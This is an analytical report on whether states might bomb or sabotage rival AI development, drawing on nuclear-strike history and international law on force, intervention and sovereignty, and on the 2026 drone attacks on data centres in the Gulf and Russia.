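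There was no public evidence of an Iranian bomb 17 months after the first strikes, but this is weak evidence that the strikes delayed one. If Iran had not decided to build a bomb, it might not have had one by then anyway. Iran certainly lost enrichment capacity, but the attackers could no longer check how much remained, as they could through the inspectors until the day they attacked.

### When governments attack and when they hold back

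*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main statistical study of states' decisions to attack nuclear programmes. It covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Three conditions made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target, and divergent foreign-policy interests, all of which make a rival's bomb look more threatening.

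The finding on violent conflict is statistically significant but imprecise. The coefficient is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. In 2020, other researchers reran the analysis behind Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate and got the same numbers. This rules out a calculation error, but because they used the same data, it doesn't test whether the pattern holds in new cases.

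Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The attack came in 2025, after the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes twice in 2024, so it fits their reasoning about past conflict better than their forecast. Their doubts that bombing would work have held up well. They argued that Iran had dispersed its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild.

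*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), an earlier version of the study, also challenged the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. But Fuhrmann's own case histories include governments that both fears seem to have restrained. With so few attacks to study, a real deterrent effect could easily fail to show up in the statistics. The most dangerous attacks may also be missing from the data because no government ever seriously considered them.

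The case most like the present rivalry is China in the early 1960s. President Kennedy worried that a Communist China would be more aggressive if it had the bomb. American officials discussed destroying key Chinese nuclear plants with Taiwanese saboteurs or tactical nuclear weapons. They decided against an attack, in part because they thought the military downsides were too great, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

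In the 1980s, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, partly because officials expected international condemnation. In 1994 the United States considered striking North Korea's reactor complex. Defense Secretary William Perry later said officials had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it", but they instead reached a deal with North Korea that lasted some years.

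China, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons after their rivals chose not to attack their programmes, but none of them has carried out the nuclear attacks those rivals feared. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner decisive power would not be reassured by this, because nuclear weapons allowed China to deter the United States but not to dominate it.

Applied to AI, the study's conditions suggest that an American attack on China is more likely than the reverse. The two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is autocratic. Every state without nuclear weapons that Fuhrmann records as a target of a strike was a non-democracy. It is doubtful that this pattern would hold for AI, because it rests on a belief that autocrats would use nuclear weapons recklessly. China's leaders have no reason to assume that American democracy would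 make an American superintelligence safe for them.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Iraq and Syria each had one main site, so a single raid could do a lot of damage. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had many sites, and American bombers missed some because the United States did not know they existed. In Choussat's model, an attacker would need to hit several dozen sites to destroy a country's AI compute, which would be closer to the 1991 campaign than to the Osirak raid. Chip production is more concentrated, but the most important plants are in Taiwan and supply both rivals. Attacking them would resemble Israel's 1979 sabotage of the French factory, but on a much larger scale.

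Commercial ownership only partly distinguishes AI companies from the nuclear sites that were attacked, some of which were also civilian. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished power plant at Bushehr, which West Germany was helping Iran to build. But AI companies have paying customers, which gives them a reason to rebuild unrelated to national security. Nuclear programmes also depended on foreign suppliers who could be embarrassed. France, for example, refused to rebuild Osirak after the raid. AI has no non-proliferation treaty or similar stigma, so a supplier would probably welcome the new orders.

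The United States and China are both at the advanced end of Braut-Hegghammer's range, where attacks have the least effect, because they have the engineers to rebuild and were already building data centres quickly. Their most valuable product, a trained model, is also easier to preserve because developers can copy it, whereas Iran has had to guard half a tonne of uranium that its enemies are hunting for. AI development may be more vulnerable in one respect. Iraq and Iran could make progress with old or home-made equipment, but a laboratory that lost access to the newest chips would fall further behind its competitors every year.

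The Osirak raid convinced a half-interested Iraqi leadership that it needed a bomb and should build it in secret. A strike on AI development could similarly push a government to pursue AGI in secret, particularly in China, where CNAS does not see AGI as developers' guiding aim. This effect would be weaker in the United States, where the leading companies are already trying to build AGI as fast as they can, though the government could still take over the effort.

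Before Iran was struck, outsiders knew far more about its nuclear progress than they know about progress inside an AI laboratory, even though large data centres are easier to see than buried centrifuges. A country under attack would cut off much of what outsiders do learn about its AI, as Iraq and Iran cut off inspectors, and its rival would have even less information when deciding whether to strike again. The United States has recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, which suggests how hard that knowledge is to recover.

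The greatest difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only state that attacked a nuclear site in a nuclear-armed country was Iraq, which fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991 and missed. Iraq was already at war with an American-led coalition. Some Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but the United States did not carry them out. The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but did not attack. An American strike on Chinese data centres would have more in common with that Soviet plan than with the raids on Iraq, Syria or Iran.

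## Whether international law permits force or sabotage to stop AI development

An open strike on another country's AI infrastructure would almost certainly be illegal under current international law. Some covert sabotage may be lawful, though states disagree about how much. The main rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that almost every state has joined. It forbids members to threaten or use force against "the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". The same ban exists in customary law, the unwritten rules that general state practice makes binding, so a government could not escape it by leaving the UN.

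### The ban on force and its exceptions

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, have studied the legality of sabotaging China's AI development. In a 2024 summary for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they list three situations in which a state may use force on another's territory: with the other state's consent, with the UN Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence against an armed attack, a right that Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves.

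Consent could provide a legal basis if a government lost control of an AI project and asked for foreign help to shut it down, but not for action against a rival that wants to continue. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an authorisation of force, so an attacker would probably have to claim self-defence. Article 51 would require it to report its action to the Council. The attacker would also bear the burden of justification, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so the victim would not have to prove that its training run was harmless.

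In international law, the prohibition on the use of force covers only armed force, so it does not apply to refusing to sell chips. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that using any weapon, including software, can count as armed force if it has the necessary effects.

The UN Charter's ban on threats of force is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because deterrence works only if the rival knows about the threat. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A government that threatened to bomb a data centre if training passed a red line would therefore break the Charter by making the threat, unless the strike itself would be lawful.

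### Self-defence against a training run

A claim of self-defence must pass several tests, the first of which is that there is an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ held that only the gravest uses of force qualify, and a training run uses no force. The court also found that international law limits a state's armaments only where that state has accepted the limit. Acquiring a very dangerous weapon is therefore not an attack, and a model in training is at most a step towards such a weapon. Corn and Jensen conclude in their Lieber Institute summary that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States.

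An attack on an AI project does not become lawful because a company, rather than a state, owns the project. Some states, including the United States, claim a right to use force against an armed group on foreign soil if the host government is unwilling or unable to stop it. Lawyers dispute this doctrine, and Terranova (2023) suggests dropping the "unable" half of the test. Even in its broadest form, the doctrine covers only responses to attacks by the group, and an AI company that is training a model has not attacked anyone.

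Fear that humans will lose control of AI is an even weaker legal basis for using force. An escaped system might do as much damage as a war, but the state hosting its developer would not have decided to attack anyone. Buchan points out that lawyers have paid little attention to whether the ban on force covers unintended damage, because with conventional weapons the intention is usually obvious. A reckless AI project looks more like a badly run nuclear reactor near a border, where neighbouring states may have a legal complaint about the danger but no right to bomb the reactor.

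The next test is imminence. Some lawyers think a state must wait until an attack has begun. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys 2020) quotes Yoram Dinstein's view that Article 51 excludes any preventive use of force. Others accept a narrow right to act first, under a standard that comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 for supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

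Pre-emptive force, which many lawyers call anticipatory self-defence, is used to stop an attack that is about to happen, and it may meet the *Caroline* standard. Preventive force is used against a danger that may arise later, and most lawyers consider it illegal. Governments often call an attack pre-emptive even when the danger is still distant.

Stopping a training run would normally be preventive. Frontier models take months to train, which leaves plenty of time for deliberation. If AI systems were designing their successors and the process took only days, as Abecassis thinks it might, the timing would come closer to Webster's standard. But only the model's completion would be imminent. An attack would still require someone to decide to use the model as a weapon and work out how.

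Necessity requires that a state have no reasonable alternative to force. A government worried about a rival's AI could negotiate, ask for inspections, impose sanctions or speed up its own research. If the government is only months behind and can probably steal the rival's finished model, it will struggle to show that bombing was the only option. It would also have to show that bombing could remove the danger, and a strike that delays a project by four to eight months may only postpone it.

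Proportionality limits the defender to the force it needs to stop the attack. In Choussat's model, the campaigns that gain the most time target dozens of sites month after month, which would be hard to justify as a limited act of defence. Strikes on chip production would be more efficient, but a third country whose factories sell to both sides has not attacked anyone.

### The last-chance argument

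Supporters of a right to strike can argue that self-defence is worthless if a state may use it only after defence has become impossible. Leys quotes the legal scholar Thomas Franck, who rejected any reading of the Charter under which states "invariably must await a first, perhaps decisive, military strike". The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts accept that a state may act during its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack would come somewhat later.

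Applied to AI, the argument would concern a state with good reason to think that its rival will use superintelligence to disarm or subjugate it. No defence would work once the system exists, so the state's last chance to act would be before training ends. The argument would hold that the state should not lose its right to survive just because the danger comes from a computer rather than an army massing at the border.

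Hendrycks and Khoja make a political version of this case. They write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and they reject the complaint by Rehman and colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage preserves a balance of power. Scher and colleagues make the legal claim directly in a draft treaty, which cites Article 51 and states that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act before superintelligence exists.

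This argument fails the last-window test because the Tallinn experts would allow early action only if the opponent is clearly committed to launching an armed attack. Franck, too, was writing about a state that expected a military strike. A developer and its government may be fully committed to building superintelligence without any plan to attack. Even a government that wanted to dominate the world might try to do so through wealth and influence, which would give its rivals no right to use force.

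The argument is also hard to confine to AI. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, makes a similar point about Iran in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, writing that the logic "has no limiting principle" if a state may attack because of capabilities that it alone expects another to develop. The Soviet Union could have used it to justify bombing American nuclear plants in 1945. The United States and China could use it against each other at the same time, and each would then have a stronger claim, because a rival preparing to bomb its data centres really would be about to launch an armed attack.

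Supporters could answer that superintelligence is a special case because, unlike most weapons, it would end every other state's ability to defend itself. This would narrow the exception, but the legality of a war would then depend on a disputed forecast about technology. The attacker would judge that forecast itself, probably on secret evidence.

The ICJ gave unusual weight to survival in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. But the judges were discussing what a state may do once it has a right to defend itself, and they did not say that fear for survival creates that right. The last-chance argument fails as a description of current law because nobody has launched or decided on an attack. It is a serious reason to change the law if its technical assumptions are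 correct.

### What states said about Osirak and Iran

Israel made a similar argument in 1981, when it defended its raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as self-defence against a future nuclear bomb. Twelve days after the raid, in *Resolution 487 (1981)*, the UN Security Council strongly condemned it as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The Council called on Israel not to repeat or threaten such acts, and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. All 15 members, including the United States, voted for the resolution.

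In the resolution, the Council recognised every state's right to develop technology for peaceful purposes, which an AI developer's government would cite. The Council also noted that Iraq had accepted international inspection of its nuclear work and that inspectors were satisfied. No AI developer could point to a similar record, because no such inspections exist. But an attacker could not accuse the developer of breaking a promise like the one Iraq made when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

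The United States voted for the resolution, but Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick explained that her government found a violation only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her explanation left open whether a preventive strike could be lawful after diplomacy had failed.

The United States carried out such a strike on Iran in 2025 and justified it in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). The mission said that the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and that peaceful measures were exhausted. It claimed collective self-defence of Israel, and described Israel's campaign as the latest stage of an armed conflict in which Iran had been attacking Israel for almost 47 years. It never called the nuclear threat imminent. According to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), critics found the letter materially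 deficient on imminence and on whether Iran controlled the groups whose attacks the letter listed. Iran called the claim legally unfounded in a reply that the United Nations (2025) circulated.

The United States used the same approach after the attack of February 2026. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations mentioned imminence but argued that any assessment of it must take account of decades of Iranian conduct. In April, the State Department's legal adviser repeated the claim that a conflict already existed, as The Algemeiner reported in *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades*. If a single war has been going on for years, each new round of bombing arguably needs no new armed attack to justify it. A critique on Just Security, a law and security website, calls this a "red herring"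 because the United States had still not shown that Iran committed the armed attack that self-defence requires.

Some lawyers defend the strikes. An article in JUSTICE argues that Israel's 2025 campaign was lawful on two independent grounds: as a response to attacks by Iran and its proxies since April 2024, and as anticipatory self-defence against an imminent threat. Most specialists disagree. Scholars who signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog, a German-based law blog, wrote that preventive self-defence has no legal basis. TRT World reported that legal experts for the German parliament concluded in March 2026 that the new war violated the UN Charter "according to prevailing opinion".

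Governments were more cautious. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres cited Article 2 in condemning the American and Israeli strikes, and that he also condemned Iran's counterattacks. VOV World reported that China's ambassador called the strikes "brazen" and that Russia's also condemned them. Yet the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect found that few Security Council members criticised the initial attack as firmly as Iran's response. Khachatryan notes that Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes as a way to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

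These reactions have weakened the ban but have not created a right to use force to prevent dangerous technology. Governments may keep quiet about an ally's conduct for political reasons. Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen think that the mild response reflects wider dissatisfaction with the rules and that the law must adapt. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, rejects this and cites a consensus of experts that the 2026 attack was illegal. The American position gives some support to the traditional rule, because Washington did not claim a general right to destroy dangerous programmes and argued instead that Iran had already been attacking.

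That choice makes Iran a poor precedent for a strike on AI. The United States and China are not in an armed conflict, and neither could produce a comparable list of attacks by the other. Each could complain about the other's hacking, but neither has treated it as the start of a war. Australia's reasoning would apply more easily to AI, because it depended on what Iran might acquire.

### Sabotage below the level of force

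If a state's AI research does not give its rivals a right of self-defence, a rival that wants to sabotage it needs an operation that does not depend on that right. Corn and Jensen consider ways to corrupt, alter or block access to the data China uses to train its AI. They doubt that corrupting the data would amount to a use of force, and they think most cyber operations do not, including some that disrupt their targets. Many lawyers believe Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed centrifuges, but as of 2024 no state had officially said so.

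Buchan's account suggests that this space is shrinking. A growing number of states hold that a cyber operation can be a use of force without physical damage if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Buchan agrees, and would include some operations that stop computers from working or that change or delete data. On this view, disabling a national AI project for months might be illegal even if no hardware was damaged. Corrupting a few documents in a huge training set would probably still not count as a use of force, because its effects would not be comparable to those of a conventional attack.

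An operation below the level of force can still break the rule against intervention. Under the ICJ's test, the act must be coercive and must concern matters that international law leaves each state free to decide, such as its economic or foreign policy. Corn and Jensen argue that the outcome the saboteur intends matters more than the corruption of data itself. If the United States meant to dictate China's choices, or to deprive China of a protected power, the operation could be coercive. They expect the answer to depend on the facts of each case, including where the data came from and how valuable the data are to AI development.

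Suppose an agency secretly lowers the quality of a Chinese model. China can still pursue whatever AI policy it likes, though with worse results, so on a narrow reading nobody has coerced it. If the agency instead announces that it will keep ruining models until China stops research on superintelligence, it is plainly trying to dictate policy. This creates a second legal problem for MAIM, because sabotage deters only if the target is warned, and the warning makes the sabotage easier to classify as illegal intervention.

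Whether a state or a company owns the AI project may also matter. A state project to build AGI is closer to a government's protected choices than a company's commercial model is, although letting companies develop AI freely is also a government policy. Corn and Jensen accept that whether data are public or private could affect this part of the test.

They conclude that carefully designed sabotage could slow China's AI development without breaking either rule, though they do not recommend sabotage. They compare it to espionage, which international law does not prohibit as such. Their argument is persuasive for small operations that do no physical damage. It weakens as the effect grows, so the sabotage that is easiest to defend legally is also the least likely to cause a long delay.

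### Sovereignty, countermeasures and necessity

The argument also depends on the unsettled question of whether sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory, is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. Corn has long argued that it is only a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on force. Britain took this position in 2018, when its attorney general said the law contained no additional prohibition on cyber activity beyond the rule against intervention.

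The opposing view is that sovereignty is itself a binding rule. The Tallinn experts held that a state violates it by using cyber means to cause physical damage or loss of function on another state's territory, whether or not it coerces anyone. France went further in 2019 and said that merely penetrating French computer systems could be a violation. If this view is right, much of the room for lawful operations that Corn and Jensen identify disappears. An agency that broke into a Chinese laboratory and spoiled a training run would violate China's sovereignty by interfering with equipment on its soil, whatever the agency's motive.

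| Operation against an AI project | Use of force? | Illegal intervention? | Breach of sovereignty, if it is a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying secrets without damage | No | No | Disputed |
| Secretly corrupting training data | Probably not | Depends on the aim | Probably |
| Disabling computers for months without physical damage | Disputed | Likely if meant to force a change of policy | Yes |
| Destroying power or cooling equipment by cyber means | Probably | Likely if meant to force a change of policy | Yes |
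| Bombing a data centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The view opposing Britain's has more support among governments that have published a position, and it fits how states treat physical intrusions. Intelligence agencies' practice is consistent with Britain's view, though, and a state whose agencies regularly enter foreign networks has an interest in denying that each intrusion breaks the law.

An act that is normally illegal may be lawful as a countermeasure, a response to another state's earlier breach of international law. Countermeasures may not involve force. They must be proportionate, aim to make the other state comply with its duties, and be reversible where possible. The injured state should normally demand compliance first, though it can skip some steps in an emergency. A state that is wrong about the original breach is responsible for its own illegal act.

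Countermeasures are mostly unavailable to a state worried about AI, because they must respond to an illegal act and its rival has not committed one. Corn and Jensen think that AI research will usually not amount to unlawful intervention. However, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate catastrophic risk from AI, partly because the right to life requires them to take precautions. If so, a government that let a company train an extremely dangerous system might be in breach, and other states could respond.

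Even then, most sabotage would make a poor countermeasure. The other government would not learn from a secret operation what it must do to comply. Destroying a model or a power plant is hard to reverse, unlike temporarily blocking access to a system. It would also be hard to show that a foreign state was the injured party before any harm had occurred.

"Attacking" Big Data (Corn and Jensen, 2023) also discusses the plea of necessity, which is separate from the necessity test in self-defence. The plea excuses a breach of international law when the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ interpreted "imminent" fairly broadly. A danger far in the future may qualify if its eventual occurrence is already certain and inevitable. Someone convinced that superintelligence will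 kill everyone could argue that the danger meets this test.

A plea of necessity would still be difficult to use. Experts disagree about the danger, so a state would struggle to show that it is certain, and the sabotage must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. A government also loses the plea if it helped to create the situation, as the United States and China arguably have by racing each other. Necessity cannot excuse aggression, so it would not cover an air strike, but it might cover limited sabotage by a state that has stayed out of the race.

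### Force under a superintelligence treaty

A treaty banning superintelligence could create the legal duty that is now missing. States that joined would be in breach if they allowed a forbidden training run, and other members could respond with countermeasures. Members might also consent in advance to stronger enforcement. The African Union's founding treaty offers a precedent, since it lets the Union intervene in a member state in grave circumstances such as genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether advance consent would still justify force if the state's government objected at the time.

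A state that never joined poses a harder problem, because under the law of treaties an agreement cannot impose duties on an outsider without its consent. Article XII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues nevertheless covers such states, though its promise not to retaliate binds only members. A targeted non-member would keep its right of self-defence, and its allies could lawfully help it fight back.

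Article XII also changes the meaning of imminence. In ordinary self-defence, the imminent event has to be an attack, but Article XII lets a member act on credible evidence that another state "imminently intends" to begin work on superintelligence. A group of states can't redefine Article 51 for everyone by agreeing on a broader reading among themselves, because obligations under the UN Charter prevail over those in other treaties. The ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states cannot set aside by agreement, so a treaty that conflicts with it is void.

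The draft by Scher and colleagues cites four precedents: UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes, and the 1998 American and British bombing of Iraq after disputes over weapons inspections. These don't settle whether international law permits force or sabotage to stop AI development. The Security Council authorised the sanctions. The United States and Britain claimed that earlier resolutions covered the 1998 bombing, but Russia and China denied this. Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes show that states sometimes use sabotage and force, but the legality of both operations is disputed.

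*Article XII*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a ban, contains a version of the clause that also requires the executive council to report on each operation to a conference of the treaty's members. This would be a check on abuse, but the state under attack would have no seat at the conference.

A treaty that nearly every state joined could change the law over time. If almost every state came to regard superintelligence as an intolerable danger and accepted force against it, their practice might create a new customary rule. A state that carried out a strike in the treaty's first years could not rely on that rule, because it would not have formed yet. Once it had formed, a state that had objected from the start could argue that it was not bound.

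### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council could immediately bind states that have not joined a treaty on superintelligence. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare a situation a threat to peace, impose measures that bind every UN member, and authorise force, even if no armed attack has occurred. In 2004 it ordered all states, including those that had not signed the relevant treaties, to prevent terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. It could make a similar order about superintelligence and authorise members to enforce it.

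Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. An abstention does not count as a veto. If the United States and China led a ban together, they would need Russia, Britain and France to support enforcement or abstain. They might manage this against a smaller state with no powerful allies. The Council could never authorize a strike on an AI project in the United States or China over that country's objection, and those two countries have the most important projects.

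The veto also lets a permanent member block condemnation of its own attacks. After American forces raided Caracas in January 2026 and captured President Nicolás Maduro, the Security Council held an emergency session, but no member proposed a resolution, according to Khachatryan. In 1981 the United States let the Council condemn Israel, which has no veto. Washington and Beijing would each veto a resolution condemning its own attack on the other's data centres.

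Khachatryan suggests turning to the General Assembly, where every member has a vote and none has a veto. The 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure allows the Assembly to meet in emergency session when the Security Council is deadlocked and to recommend collective action. A large majority would carry political weight, but a recommendation does not bind states as a Council decision does. Most lawyers also doubt that it could make an otherwise illegal attack lawful. The ICJ can rule on a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, and the United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

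Legal pressure is more likely to come from allies. The German parliament's experts also examined whether Germany could bear responsibility if the United States used bases such as Ramstein for attacks on Iran. An ally asked to provide an airfield, airspace or intelligence for a strike on Chinese AI would face the same question, but the claim of self-defence would be weaker and the target would be a nuclear-armed state.

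## Data centres attacked in 2026 and the law of targeting them

Data centres came under attack in two wars in 2026, both of which had begun for reasons unrelated to AI. The attacks are the first substantial evidence of how well data centres withstand bombardment and how quickly their owners recover. They also fall under a separate body of law, which governs what an army may attack during a war, regardless of whether starting the war was justified.

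### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The strikes started fires and disrupted power, and fire-suppression systems caused water damage. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone strike nearby. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March, found it unclear whether Iran had targeted that site. People in the UAE could not use many banking and food-delivery apps, and the sites there were still not working normally on 11 March.

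Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Drones can't reveal what a server is doing, so Iran more likely attacked because it suspected that American forces were using the sites. There is no public evidence that they were. The US military buys cloud services from Amazon, but normally requires contractors to keep its data in the United States or on military premises. According to Just Security, any military use of the Gulf sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing data, because AI for urgent operations works faster when the computers are close to the fighting.

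More than six months after the strikes, MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that a damaged Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and the one in Bahrain were still mostly offline. Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs. In September the company concluded that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

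In May 2025 the UAE had announced a much larger data-centre complex, which would draw 5 gigawatts and have the American company OpenAI as its first tenant. Iran has explicitly threatened the complex. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE was revising the plan after the Iranian attacks, and MSN reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed.

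In April there were also reports of a US-Israeli strike on the computing centre of Sharif University in Tehran. University computers are so small that slowing frontier AI is an unlikely motive for the strike.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres in late September, according to Nhamo's opinion column *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road* (2026). Moscow said the sites handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, but offered no evidence. It mockingly called its campaign a "forced digital detox" (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'*, 2026).

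Ukraine responded on 8 October, when a drone set fire to a data centre in Sasovo that belonged to Yandex, one of Russia's largest internet and cloud companies. The site shut down, but nobody was hurt. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that traffic on Yandex's network fell to about 70 percent of normal while the company moved work to its other sites. Within two days, a second attack hit a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga and knocked parts of it offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that the next attack targeted a Yandex data centre in Vladimir.

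On 14 October drones hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in Balakovo. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that the attack on the city killed one person and damaged several residential buildings. Sberbank is also one of Russia's two leading AI developers, and the site was due to house the country's biggest supercomputer from 2027. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports that a server farm of the social network VKontakte was also a target. Another attack that month damaged a government site reportedly holding tax records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*.

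The sites hit in October held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By 11 November their owners had restored most services, but the newspaper Kommersant expected full repairs to take up to six months. Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. It blamed the loss of the rest on critical damage to equipment and on customers who had kept no backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

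### Whether slowing AI was a purpose

Iran and Russia both gave military reasons for their attacks, and neither mentioned AI development. Ukraine has no frontier AI industry for Russia to slow. The Gulf attacks may well delay AI projects by making investors and tenants nervous, but the delay looks like a side effect. Iran's threat against the planned campus is closer to the definition of a slowing operation because the campus is meant for AI, but Iran had a simpler motive, to punish its neighbours and American companies for the war.

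Ukraine's strikes are the hardest to classify. President Volodymyr Zelensky explained them as retaliation, in a statement quoted in the headline of Hyatt (2026), *'We always respond in kind'*. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story, described the attacks as "appearing to target" Russia's hopes of matching American and Chinese AI. Rivera (2026), in *Ukraine's Drone Strikes on Yandex Data Centers Disrupt Russia's Digital Core*, says Kyiv made a deliberate effort to dismantle Russian AI infrastructure. That would make the strikes an operation to slow AI development, but the account is second-hand and goes well beyond Zelensky's explanation.

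The choice of targets weakly supports the AI theory. The Yandex sites that Ukraine hit housed all three of the company's working supercomputers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, two of the sites combined AI work with ordinary cloud services. But Yandex has only five large data centres in Russia, so someone who picked three at random would have a 30 percent chance of hitting both.

The Balakovo strike is better evidence because it brought Ukraine little immediate military benefit. The building was unfinished and not yet in use. Ukraine might have chosen the site because a supercomputer was planned there, or because it was a large and expensive asset of a state-controlled bank.

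Ukraine struck about two weeks after the Russian attacks, which fits retaliation, and each country had already hit the other's refineries, power stations, ports and e-commerce companies. Ukraine would probably have attacked Yandex at that time even if the company had no AI models. Slowing Russian AI was most likely a side effect of the Yandex strikes, and may have been a secondary purpose at Balakovo.

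Neither developer is at the frontier. Sberbank estimates that Russian models are up to nine months behind American and Chinese ones, while a Kremlin-aligned university says the gap could be as much as three to five years. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race.

The effect on Russia itself could last much longer, because sanctions make its chips hard to replace. Yandex's supercomputers used Nvidia A100s, a 2020 model that Russia must now import through intermediaries at high cost. By 14 October neither company had said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers. A month later, *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the attacks had damaged some.

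A strike delays a developer for much longer if new chips arrive slowly. Suppose a strike destroys half of a developer's chips but new ones keep arriving as planned, as in the earlier worked example. If its compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, the developer needs about five months to regain its pre-strike total. If sanctions hold growth to 20 percent a year, it needs more than two years. The United States and China are much closer to the first case than Russia is.

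### How vulnerable the sites were

The attacks show that drones can shut down a large commercial data centre for months. Such a site is big and cannot move, and a small explosion can start a fire or cause damage that spreads through the power supply and cooling. Yandex had spent about $75 million on Sasovo over 11 years, according to Nhamo, and an attack on a single night shut it down completely.

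Services recovered much faster than buildings because Amazon and Yandex could send customers to other sites. Most of the permanent losses fell on people whose data existed in only one place. A company training a frontier model might find it harder to move, because it would need another large group of advanced chips to continue the run, and its rivals or its own customers might already be using those chips.

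None of the attacks was on a site that its owner had prepared for war. Russia has extensive air defences, so the October strikes show that even a major military power can't protect every building. But after the first strikes, Russia's digital ministry was still discussing with the military how to protect data centres, which suggests that these sites had little protection of their own. The lack of disruption at Sberbank is more simply explained by the bank not yet depending on its unfinished building than by better security, which some Russian commentators credited.

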